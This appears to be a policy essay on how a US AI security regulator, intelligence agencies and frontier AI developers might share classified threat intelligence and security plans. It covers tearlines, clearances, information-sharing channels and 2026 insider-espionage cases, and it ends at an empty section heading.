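# Classified and controlled information flows between a security regulator and AI licensees

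## What a security regulator and an AI developer would need to tell each other

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train some of the most capable AI models. A model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are among a developer's most valuable assets. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training, and can try to remove the developer's restrictions on its use. A government worried about this could refuse to license developers that guard their weights poorly. It would then need a security regulator, a public body that sets security requirements and checks whether each licensee meets them.

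The United States has no federal licence of this kind for AI, but it has long experience of security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid and banks. In each of these sectors, the regulator could not judge a company's security unless the two exchanged information that neither wanted an attacker to read. The government gives the company threat intelligence, which covers who is attacking, what methods they use and how to detect them. The licensee gives the regulator a security plan that describes its defences, including access rules, network design, guarding and known weaknesses.

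### One licensee and two documents

Suppose a licensee keeps its weights in three data centres, about sixty of its employees can read them, and a foreign intelligence service wants a copy. The regulator has to decide whether the licensee's defences would stop the service from stealing them.

The licensee knows its buildings and networks better than any official will. It knows who the sixty people are, which contractor services the cooling plant, and that the servers at one site still use an old remote-management card that the engineers plan to replace in spring. It knows much less about the attacker. Its staff can read the access logs, but an intruder with an employee's password leaves entries much like the employee's, and it is hard to search millions of lines without knowing what to look for.

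An intelligence agency may hold the missing information. It may have learned, from an intercepted message or a source inside the foreign service, that the service has a working attack on that model of card and has begun to approach people who work for cooling contractors. The agency cannot tell how much this matters, because it does not know which cards the licensee uses or who repairs its pumps.

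To judge whether a developer's security plan is adequate, the regulator needs to know both the plan and the attacker it must stop. A plan that would stop a criminal gang may fail against a state that can place an employee in the company and wait two years. A regulator that knew everything about a foreign intelligence service but had never seen the plan could offer only general advice. The regulator would probably not collect intelligence itself, so it would depend on other agencies for the reports it passed on to the developer.

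Either document would help an attacker. A foreign service that obtained the threat report would learn that someone had discovered its method, and could often work out how. For example, if only four people knew of the approach to the contractor, the service could infer that one of them had talked. The service would change its method, and the source might go to prison. The security plan would help an attacker more directly by identifying the people worth approaching, the corridors without cameras, the guards' response time, and the card that nobody will replace until spring. The regulator's comments on the plan may be even more useful, because a letter listing deficiencies saves the attacker from having to find them.

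Threat intelligence also tends to lose its value quickly, because attackers can drop a technique within days of learning that defenders have spotted it. But the layout of a data centre changes slowly, so a stolen plan would still be mostly accurate a year later. A regulator with a dozen licensees would hold plans for all of them, which would make its files a better target than any one company's.

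Either party's carelessness can harm the other. The government may lose a source if an employee of the licensee forwards its briefing, and the licensee has to rebuild its defences if an official mislays the licensee's security plan. Neither has much reason to be candid until it knows what rules the other must follow when handling its information.

### Classified, controlled and commercially confidential

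In the United States, such material falls into three broad tiers. The strictest is classified information, which the government labels Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much damage disclosure would do to national security. The threat report would start in this tier. The second is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified federal information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Reading CUI doesn't require a security clearance, which is the government's finding that a person may see classified material. The third is commercially confidential information, which a company keeps secret for its own business reasons, such as chip designs or contract terms.

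A document's tier can change as it changes hands. The licensee's plan begins as a commercial secret, because officials can classify only information the government owns, produces or controls. Once the regulator takes a copy, it could handle that copy as CUI if a law or rule provides for it. If an analyst then writes a memo that compares the plan with the intelligence about the remote-management card, the memo would probably be classified. The licensee's engineers could then be unable to read the government's assessment of their own network.

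To read a classified file, a person must have both a clearance and a need to know, which means that their duties require the information. The head of data-centre security might need to know what is in the threat report when the chief executive does not. A careful regulator would also limit access to security plans by need to know, so that an inspector assigned to one developer could not browse its competitors' plans.

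The tiers also differ in whom they bind. The Trade Secrets Act, a federal criminal statute, forbids federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. It doesn't restrict the company, which may show its own plan to an investor or publish it. The CUI rules bind agencies and apply to a company only through a contract or other agreement. Classification binds people in both the government and the company. The company's employees must sign a nondisclosure agreement before they see classified information, and they can face prosecution if they leak it.

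Officials would have to protect the plan, but the hypothetical licensee could decide for itself how to protect the copy in its own offices. Congress closed this gap for nuclear plants with Safeguards Information, a category whose rules bind plant operators as well as officials, but there is no federal equivalent for frontier AI.

### What the public cases establish about the threat

All these arrangements are based on the assumption that the attacker is a state. The public court cases involve insiders at frontier developers who took, or allegedly took, secrets, but so far none has proved that a state was behind it.

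Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the chips, network cards and software in the data centres where Google trains large models. The department does not list model weights among the stolen secrets. During the same period, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was starting to found another. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

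Only Ding's theft convictions still stand. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Timing seems to have mattered, because the judge's order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, concerns what Ding knew or intended during the months when he was copying files, and he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai only in late 2023. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to twelve months less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, MLex reported in *Former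 Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) put the number of sanctioned entities at five in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

Even if treated as an ordinary theft, the case shows how little an employer may see. Prosecutors said that Ding did not tell Google about either Chinese company, and that while he was in China promoting his own firm, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was at the office. Google's badge records, the sort of evidence a security plan relies on, were therefore wrong. An intelligence service that watches foreign recruitment programmes might have had a better chance of noticing him, and it could warn a company on much weaker evidence than a jury needs. That does not mean any agency had such information about Ding at the time.

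On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in a conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who worked at OpenAI as an engineer, on 8 or 9 October (accounts differ). Prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept oral communications, which carries at most five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. A judge released him in late November on a $1 million bond, and the trial should begin in January 2027, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

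The charges do not include any role by a foreign government, though prosecutors' filings point towards one. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan's laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government, and that he was in touch with the Saudi communications minister, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which cites the Financial Times. His lawyers say prosecutors have produced no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence. The judge who granted him bail cited insufficient evidence that he spied for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. OpenAI has no indication that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, Kikar HaShabbat reported in *הסיפור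 שמסעיר את ארה"ב*.

The allegation is relevant to a security regulator because, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of the criminal complaint, people used the room to discuss proprietary research, product plans and dealings with governments. A meeting with officials to go through a security plan could easily take place in such a room, and a recorder behind the television would capture what was said however the paper copy was marked. Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI productivity tool, for details of the company's meetings with Saudi officials. If so, a developer's need-to-know rules have to cover what its search and AI tools will retrieve for an employee, as well as who can open the filing cabinet.

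### US law and policy at the end of 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the nearest thing to a federal framework for these exchanges. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sixty days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework. The benchmarking process measures AI models' cyber capabilities and sets the threshold at which the NSA's director designates a "covered frontier model". Agencies may share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Under the voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider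 risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure govern that access. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Trump had abandoned a draft with a 90-day window, and that an earlier unsigned draft would have made the scheme mandatory.

Information moves both ways here, but little of it is what the hypothetical regulator and licensee need. The government gives the developer test results about a model's hacking ability, and the developer gives the government access to the model. The confidentiality terms cover that access. Section 3 makes no provision for a developer to submit a plan of its defences, or for an agency to warn it which foreign service is trying to steal its weights. The clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that section 2 sets up under the Treasury comes closer. It might get the licensee's remote-management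 card patched, if whoever knew of the flaw was willing to share it.

The White House has committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as The Next Web notes in *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The White House has also accused China of industrial-scale distillation, which is training a new model on the outputs of someone else's model.

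Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* calls this an explicit prohibition on licensing, which overstates it. The clause limits how officials may read one section of one order, and Congress could still create a licence by statute. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, from the law firm McDermott, describes a softer route to obligation, in which the voluntary framework gradually becomes a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect of a company. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that a company could enforce against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked from an agency would have to rely on its agreement with that agency or on some other law.

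Outsiders cannot judge how good those agreements are. The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It still had not published the text on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

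On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump has told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence"). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). If the auditor's work extends to security, another outside party will receive information about each company's defences.

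On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. Its chair is Jay Clayton, who as Director of National Intelligence oversees the agencies that hold the threat intelligence developers lack. According to Trump's post, which AFP reproduced in *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), the Force's other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. After the Force's first meeting, on 16 October, Clayton called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" and cited the OpenAI recorder, though he did not attribute that case to a state.

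The Force does not grant licences. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration is not presenting it as a conventional regulator. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Force's charter calls for a review of how the government learns of breaches and hacks, and for recommendations to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. Clayton has 120 days to report, so the report would be due about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

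By then Democrats will hold majorities in both houses of a new Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a pending bill, to expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties. The changes they describe do not include a security licence.

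## How threat intelligence reaches AI developers

Suppose an American agency has learned of both threats to the licensee in the earlier example. An intercepted message revealed the attack on its remote-management cards, and a source inside the foreign service reported the approach to its cooling contractors. The licensee's security team could act within days of hearing about either threat, but several officials must first agree to tell it, and each may shorten or delay the warning.

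### From the intercept to the server room

An analyst at the agency first writes an intelligence report for officials with clearances. US agencies usually replace the name of an American company with a phrase such as "a US AI developer", because their privacy rules protect companies as well as citizens. An official who wants the name has to request it and explain why they need it. The regulator might therefore learn that a foreign intelligence service is trying to obtain a developer's model weights without learning which licensee to contact.

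Reports that could expose a source are often marked ORCON, for "originator controlled". Officials who receive one may not pass it outside their organisation or quote it in another document without permission from the agency that produced it.

The agency may have good reasons to refuse. A leak could expose its source inside the foreign service. The agency may also be using the same flaw in the card for its own spying, and a warning would probably lead to a patch. If an allied government supplied the intercept, that government can refuse too. The regulator could take the dispute to more senior officials, who would have to weigh the risk of a theft against the risk of losing a source they expect to need again.

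If the agency agrees, an analyst writes a tearline. The name comes from printing the releasable text below a line so that an official could tear it off and hand it over. The tearline has a lower classification than the rest of the report, or none. The analyst keeps the warning and removes whatever would show how the agency got it, which here means the wording of the intercept, the date of the approach and probably the name of the contractor. Removing these details also leaves the licensee unable to judge how far to trust the warning. A sentence such as "a state-sponsored actor may target remote-management hardware" could rest on a stolen technical manual or on an analyst's hunch.

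An analyst who expects to share a report can write the tearline at the same time, and the company could have it that day. If the regulator asks for one afterwards, it takes longer, because a reviewer must then decide what is safe to release and clear the wording with whoever runs the source. Agencies do not seem to publish how long this takes. A licensee that waits two months may receive instructions for detecting an attack that has already stopped. The news about the contractor would stay useful for longer, since an intelligence service can take many months to recruit someone.

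At the licensee, an engineer might turn the tearline into a detection rule that raises an alert whenever someone logs in to a card from outside the administrators' network. This takes an afternoon if the cards already send their logs to the company's monitoring system, and perhaps weeks if they don't. If technicians often log in from home, the rule can produce so many false alerts that somebody switches it off.

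The warning about the contractor is harder to act on. Without names, the licensee can escort every cooling technician and check which of them have badges for the server hall. If it learns a name, it could keep that technician off the site, but it might not be able to tell him why, and its lawyers may refuse to act on an allegation he cannot answer. He may also have done nothing wrong. The source may know only that the service approached him, and he may have refused.

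The licensee's response can expose the source. If the licensee removes every card in one weekend, the foreign intelligence service may guess that someone warned the licensee. The agency might therefore release the tearline only if the licensee responds in a way that has another explanation, such as bringing forward a replacement already planned for spring.

### The same warning in three forms

The table shows what three documents about this threat might contain. All the details are invented.

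| | Classified report | Unclassified tearline | Public advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The foreign service and the unit responsible | "A state-sponsored actor" | "State-sponsored actors", perhaps with a country |
| Method | The card model, the flaw and extracts from the intercept | The card's manufacturer and the kind of login to watch for | Advice to patch and isolate remote-management cards of any make |
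| People approached | Staff of two cooling contractors, one of them by name | "Facilities contractors" | General advice on vetting suppliers |
| Targets | The licensee and one competitor | "Your organisation" | AI data centres |
| Readers | Officials and employees with a clearance and a need to know | The licensee's security staff | Anyone, including the foreign service |
| What the licensee can do | Replace the cards at the most exposed site and check one contractor | Write the detection rule and escort technicians | Compare its settings with a checklist |
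| What the foreign service learns if it reads the document | Probably who betrayed it | That someone has noticed its interest in the cards | That defenders in general are watching such cards |

The tearline is nearly as useful as the full report for writing a detection rule, because the engineer needs to know what to look for but not who is behind it. It is much less useful to a chief executive deciding whether to spend several million dollars on new cards before spring. He will want to know how sure the agency is, and the tearline omits most of the evidence on that point. One solution is for a single cleared employee to read the full report and vouch for the tearline to everyone else.

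The regulator would need the classified version because it has to decide what sort of attacker a plan must stop, and "a state-sponsored actor" is too vague for that. Nuclear regulators call their official description of the attacker a design basis threat. The public advisory would help smaller developers that no agency has thought to warn.

### The channels

In a defensive briefing, FBI agents visit one company and tell its executives or security staff that a foreign intelligence service is interested in them. The briefing is usually unclassified. Meeting in person suits the contractor problem because the agents can answer questions and may say things they would not put in writing. Other developers with the same cards hear nothing unless the FBI visits them too.

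A classified briefing can include most of the original report, but only employees with clearances may attend, and they normally have to leave their phones and notes behind. They then return to engineers who were not briefed. If a security chief asks these engineers for an alert on logins from three particular addresses, they may set it up without being given a reason, but the request itself could disclose something secret.

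Automated feeds can send indicators, such as the internet address of an attacker's server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, straight to a company's monitoring tools within minutes. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has run one called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) since 2016, according to the training company SANS. Such a feed could easily include an address that the foreign service uses to reach the cards, but not the approach to the contractor, because monitoring tools cannot detect a conversation in a bar.

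Companies in many industries also exchange warnings, and receive them from the government, through a membership body called an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). The Trump administration promised an ISAC for AI in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, but it does not seem to have opened. The last firm public update came in February 2026 from Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity and later its acting director. He said that a draft memo was "working its way through" the agencies and that there was no timeline, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He wanted to get the design right so that companies would not feel the need to set up a parallel group later.

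An AI-ISAC might not have helped the licensee much anyway. The plan's stated aim was to spread information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, so it was meant to serve a bank worried about AI-written malware as much as a developer worried about spies. Cybersecurity Dive expected AI companies to exchange information and brief the government on their findings, so information would have flowed mostly from the companies to the government.

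The leading developers already have a private channel for sharing threat information, the Frontier Model Forum. It is an industry-funded non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six have signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to *The AI Security Landscape*, the testimony that the forum's head, Chris Meserole (2026), gave to a House subcommittee. A member that caught the foreign service attacking its own cards could warn the other five. But xAI is not a member, and no member can intercept a foreign service's messages.

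In July 2026 CISA set up ANCHOR-CI, a family of councils in which officials and critical infrastructure operators exchange threat information (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). AI is not yet an official critical infrastructure sector, but *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to make it one, with CISA as the lead agency. The same month, the White House brought AI developers and essential services together to share software vulnerabilities that AI systems find (The Straits Times, *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*).

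Staff at Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse set up under the June executive order, check reports of flaws, remove duplicates and pass the findings to software vendors through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. A patch sent this way would not reveal who had planned to attack whom, but the licensee would still know nothing about the contractor.

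### NSPM-11 and its October deadline

Three days after that executive order, on 5 June, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). Section 4(c) comes closer than anything in the order to the downward flow of information that a licensee would need. It gives the secretaries of war and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies through the NSA's AI Security Center. The partnerships are meant to help secure the country's most advanced AI, including against malicious distillation.

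The partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, help with vetting personnel, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, joint security research, better protection for data centres and the kind of technical support that weapons contractors get. Help with vetting could matter a great deal to the licensee, since an agency can check a cooling technician against records that no employer can see. But everything is optional. A company may decline, an agency may offer only the exercises, and under section 7(c) no company can go to court over a warning it did not receive.

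No agency appears to have announced a partnership under section 4(c) at the 3 October 2026 deadline or since. That is weak evidence that none exists, because both the NSA and a developer might prefer to keep one quiet. The NSA has been discreet about related work. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August the agency's deputy director described its part in the government's voluntary model testing without saying which companies had joined.

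Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the agreements allow tests in classified settings. CAISI could probably hold threat briefings in the same settings, although the agreements concern what the models can do, not who is trying to steal them.

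Section 3(b) of the same memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policies in section 2. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able to disable or alter a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year, and threat-intelligence sharing is one of the permitted grounds. The agency head must report each exception in writing to two White House officials within 30 days.

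If a developer received threat warnings as part of a government contract, it could lose them in a dispute over how its model is used. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. In the same article, Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, counts threat-intelligence sharing among the incentives that the government offers companies, with the loss of contracts as the penalty. Section 3(b) covers contracts, so an agency could presumably still warn a company in dispute with the Pentagon outside any contract. A security regulator would want the warnings to continue during a dispute, because the model's weights would be just as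 valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

### A warning to everyone

On 8 September 2026 three agencies published a warning that any developer could read. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) bears the label TLP:CLEAR, which means that recipients may share it without restriction. (TLP, the Traffic Light Protocol, is a set of labels that security teams use for this purpose.)

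The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. They said the Chinese government "likely" knew. According to the advisory, the companies got around regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and used software that switched to another route if one was blocked.

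According to the agencies' advice, signs of distillation include accounts that run day and night without the breaks a human would take, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, and sudden changes in identifying data (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026). A developer that suspects an account can show it less of the model's reasoning, or switch it to a weaker model without telling the user. The agencies also urged developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records, because a campaign spread over many providers may look like ordinary use to each of them.

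The six accused companies can also read this advice. An engineer who learns that constant use reveals these accounts can program them to go idle at lunchtime and on weekends. The agencies say the campaigns already include checks for defensive countermeasures, and the people running those checks can learn from the advisory what to expect. A private warning to the affected developers might have stayed useful for longer, but it would not have reached most of the smaller resellers whose records would help expose a campaign.

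Publishing the advisory probably revealed few secrets. The White House had already made the main accusation on 23 April, in a memo to federal agencies from its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The advisory came four and a half months later, and nearly two years after the first campaigns it describes. The agencies may have learned of the early campaigns only in 2026, so these dates don't show how long they took to release what they knew.

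The advisory is also hard to check. It lists American models that DeepSeek allegedly copied from between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek kept updating V3 that year, so the advisory's dates may just be imprecise. A developer with only the public version can't tell whether that is the reason, though an official with access to the underlying reports could.

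The advisory would be of little help to the licensee in the example. In distillation, the attacker sends questions to a model that the developer offers to customers. The foreign service wants the weights themselves, and subscription patterns would not reveal an intruder on a remote-management card.

### How well sharing has worked

AIS, CISA's automated feed, is the best publicly documented of these channels, and its record is discouraging. A 2024 audit by the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), quoted in The Record, found that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, while the number of indicators shared fell by 93%. The Inspector General partly blamed CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data.

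The volume fell much faster than the membership, which suggests that a few large contributors had supplied most of the indicators. CISA attributed part of the drop to one federal partner that stopped sharing, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The Washington Times (2024) reported that concerns about CISA's own security also contributed. An AI regulator with a dozen licensees could have the same problem, since a feed that draws mainly on two agencies will nearly stop if one of them loses confidence in its operator.

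Having more participants would not prove that information sharing worked. CISA increased the number of federal participants by more than 15% and non-federal participants by 13% in 2019 and 2020, but the DHS Inspector General's office (DHS OIG, 2022) found that it had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. The information participants received was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to a passage quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. A company may reasonably ignore a list of ten thousand addresses if it isn't told who used them or why.

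Other reviews are more favorable. According to Mondaq, the inspectors general of the intelligence agencies and six departments judged sharing under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 adequate, with some barriers remaining. The DHS OIG's follow-up on 2023 and 2024, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), found that CISA had met the Act's requirements but had not decided what to do with AIS after the Act expires.

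All this concerns technical indicators sent to many organisations at once, so it provides little evidence on whether an agency would warn one AI developer about one foreign service. The public evidence on that question is mostly opinion. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. They may well be right, but former officials cannot easily describe successes in public, and a hearing on spies in AI labs is more likely to attract witnesses who see a problem. Only the government could test their claim, because the test would require counting the occasions when an agency knew of a threat to a developer and measuring how long the developer waited to hear of it.

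### The case for a fusion centre

A fusion centre brings together analysts from several agencies, and sometimes from companies, to share what they know. Rebecca Hersman proposes one for AI in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (*War on the Rocks*, 2026). Her main example is the government's dispute with Anthropic over Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. On 12 June 2026 the government forced the company to withdraw Mythos and its more restricted version, Fable 5. Anthropic objected that the government had acted over a narrow way of bypassing the model's restrictions, and it restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement. Hersman writes that the two sides had no shared facts and made up the rules as they went along.

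Hersman worries more about people misusing a model than stealing it. She argues that government and industry have at least some unclassified channels for sharing information about hacking but none for biological weapons, and that information about who is trying to build such weapons is highly classified. A developer therefore has to decide which biology questions its model should refuse without knowing what those people are working on. Hersman cites similar conclusions from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which wants a "federal fusion point for AI risk information", and from two other think tanks that want the government to share more with developers.

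For the licensee with the old cards, the main attraction would be speed. If the agency's analyst sat across the room from a cleared employee of the licensee, she could ask which make of card the company used and learn within a minute whether the intercept mattered. They could then agree on a tearline that contained only what the engineers needed. The originator would still have to give permission, but a specific sentence for a specific reader is easier to approve than a general request.

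Meserole thinks building on existing channels would be faster than setting up new institutions. He would rather have clear guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain what they tell the government. The IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* similarly argues for using existing centres instead of creating an AI-ISAC. Meserole's organisation and the IT-ISAC are not neutral, because both run channels that a new body might displace. But companies do need to know the legal position before they share anything through any channel, and a new office would not settle it for them.

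Meserole also warns that important signals can get lost in a growing volume of technical information. Two days after the distillation advisory came out, WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026) passed it on to water utilities, although few utilities have frontier models. That did no harm, but a centre that measured itself by the number of warnings it sent could easily end up like AIS.

A fusion centre would also hold in one place the reports that agencies most want to protect and details of the weaknesses that companies most want to hide, so a single disloyal employee there could do more damage than one at any licensee. Distrust of the government might also lead companies to hold back information. Hersman concedes that trust is low after the Mythos dispute, and a developer whose product the government had just pulled might hesitate to tell officials which of its cards were out of date.

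It is also unclear who would run the AI-ISAC. CISA has the closest ties with industry, but when the Action Plan appeared, Cybersecurity Dive noted that layoffs could make it harder for the agency to manage one. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was missing from public discussions of the new White House task force in November 2026, and that experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. The NSA has the intelligence but also the strongest reasons to keep it secret. On 12 November, the task force discussed standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Those reports would go to the government, and developers would still depend on an agency's willingness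 to release warnings.

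## Clearing a company and its staff to receive classified information

An agency may agree to give the licensee its full report on the remote-management cards and still be unable to hand it over. If the report is Secret, the licensee may have nobody who can lawfully read it and nowhere to keep it. The government would first have to make separate decisions about the company, its managers, the person who will read the report and the safe that will hold it.

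### From a sponsor to a safe

The National Industrial Security Program governs classified information that federal agencies release to contractors, licensees and other private bodies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A federal contracting office or a company that already has a clearance must sponsor it, and the access must serve a legitimate government need. These rules suit an aircraft maker with a Pentagon contract, but an AI developer that only wants to know who is trying to steal from it may struggle to find a sponsor.

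An AI security licence could establish a company's need for classified access, because *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, counts licences among the agreements that can require such access. Only five bodies run clearance systems for companies: the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants. An AI regulator outside that group would need an agreement with the Defense Department, whose Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) would then vet the company.

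The company must have a senior manager in charge, a security officer and a head of its insider-threat programme, all with clearances. One employee can hold the last two posts. The government may also require clearances for other directors and large shareholders, or let the board formally exclude them from classified information. Clearing the senior manager helps the licensee because that person's duties under the Code of Federal Regulations include making decisions based on classified threat reporting, such as whether to replace the cards early.

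A facility clearance allows the company's cleared staff to read the report, but the company can keep it only if the government separately approves its storage. The government must also authorise any computer before the company uses it for classified work, which rules out the licensee's ordinary laptops and chat system. Anyone who opens the safe needs a personal clearance.

According to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a recruitment site for cleared workers, DCSA charges companies no fee and publishes no average processing time. The guide cites official deadlines for companies, which have 20 days after DCSA accepts a sponsorship to file their governance documents and 45 days to submit their managers' background forms and fingerprints. DCSA has no matching deadline for its own decision. The guide also cites official figures showing that DCSA issued 1,132 facility clearances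 in fiscal 2025 and had 247 cases pending, but these counts don't measure how long a typical company waited.

DCSA handles 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and sends back 67% of them because something is missing. One common fault is an ownership chart that does not trace control up to the ultimate parent company. A developer that has raised money from dozens of funds would need to prepare this chart carefully.

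DCSA can shorten the wait in two ways. It can grant an interim clearance while investigations continue. It can also grant a limited clearance for a single agreement or circumstance, if the sponsoring agency explains the compelling need and accepts the risk in writing. A limited clearance could suit a regulator with one urgent report to share, although the company would still have to meet the other requirements.

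### A briefing with nothing to take away

A one-time read-in avoids the storage problem because a named person hears a classified briefing and keeps no record of it. She still needs a clearance or some form of temporary approval, but the company doesn't need a safe. This works for a short warning, such as the name of the cooling contractor, but works badly for forty internet addresses or a twelve-page description of a flaw, because she would have to memorize them.

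Classified information remains classified when someone carries it only in memory. Suppose a licensee's security chief learns which card a foreign intelligence service can attack and how. The engineer who looks after those cards is Canadian and has no clearance. He needs the information to do his job, but the security chief cannot tell him, because the Code of Federal Regulations also requires a clearance and a signed nondisclosure agreement.

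She can ask him to secure the cards, and he sensibly cuts them off from the internet. But the attack starts from a laptop that maintenance technicians plug in inside the server hall, so his fix doesn't stop it. She knows this but can't explain his mistake without disclosing the method. She can't describe the attack in the company's ticketing system either, because that would put classified information on an unapproved computer.

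The best remedy is for the cleared employee to agree on a tearline (wording she can share with uncleared colleagues) with the agency before she leaves the briefing. "Disable card access from maintenance ports" might reveal little about the source, and an engineer could act on it that afternoon. Without a tearline, the employee would have to order the change without explaining why and hope that nobody reverses it.

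The licensee could also clear an engineer at each site in advance. The program's rules discourage this, since inspectors check that a company has cleared only the minimum number of people its classified contracts require. A security regulator would have to win agreement that defending the weights justifies clearing engineers who do no other classified work.

### Foreign investors and foreign researchers

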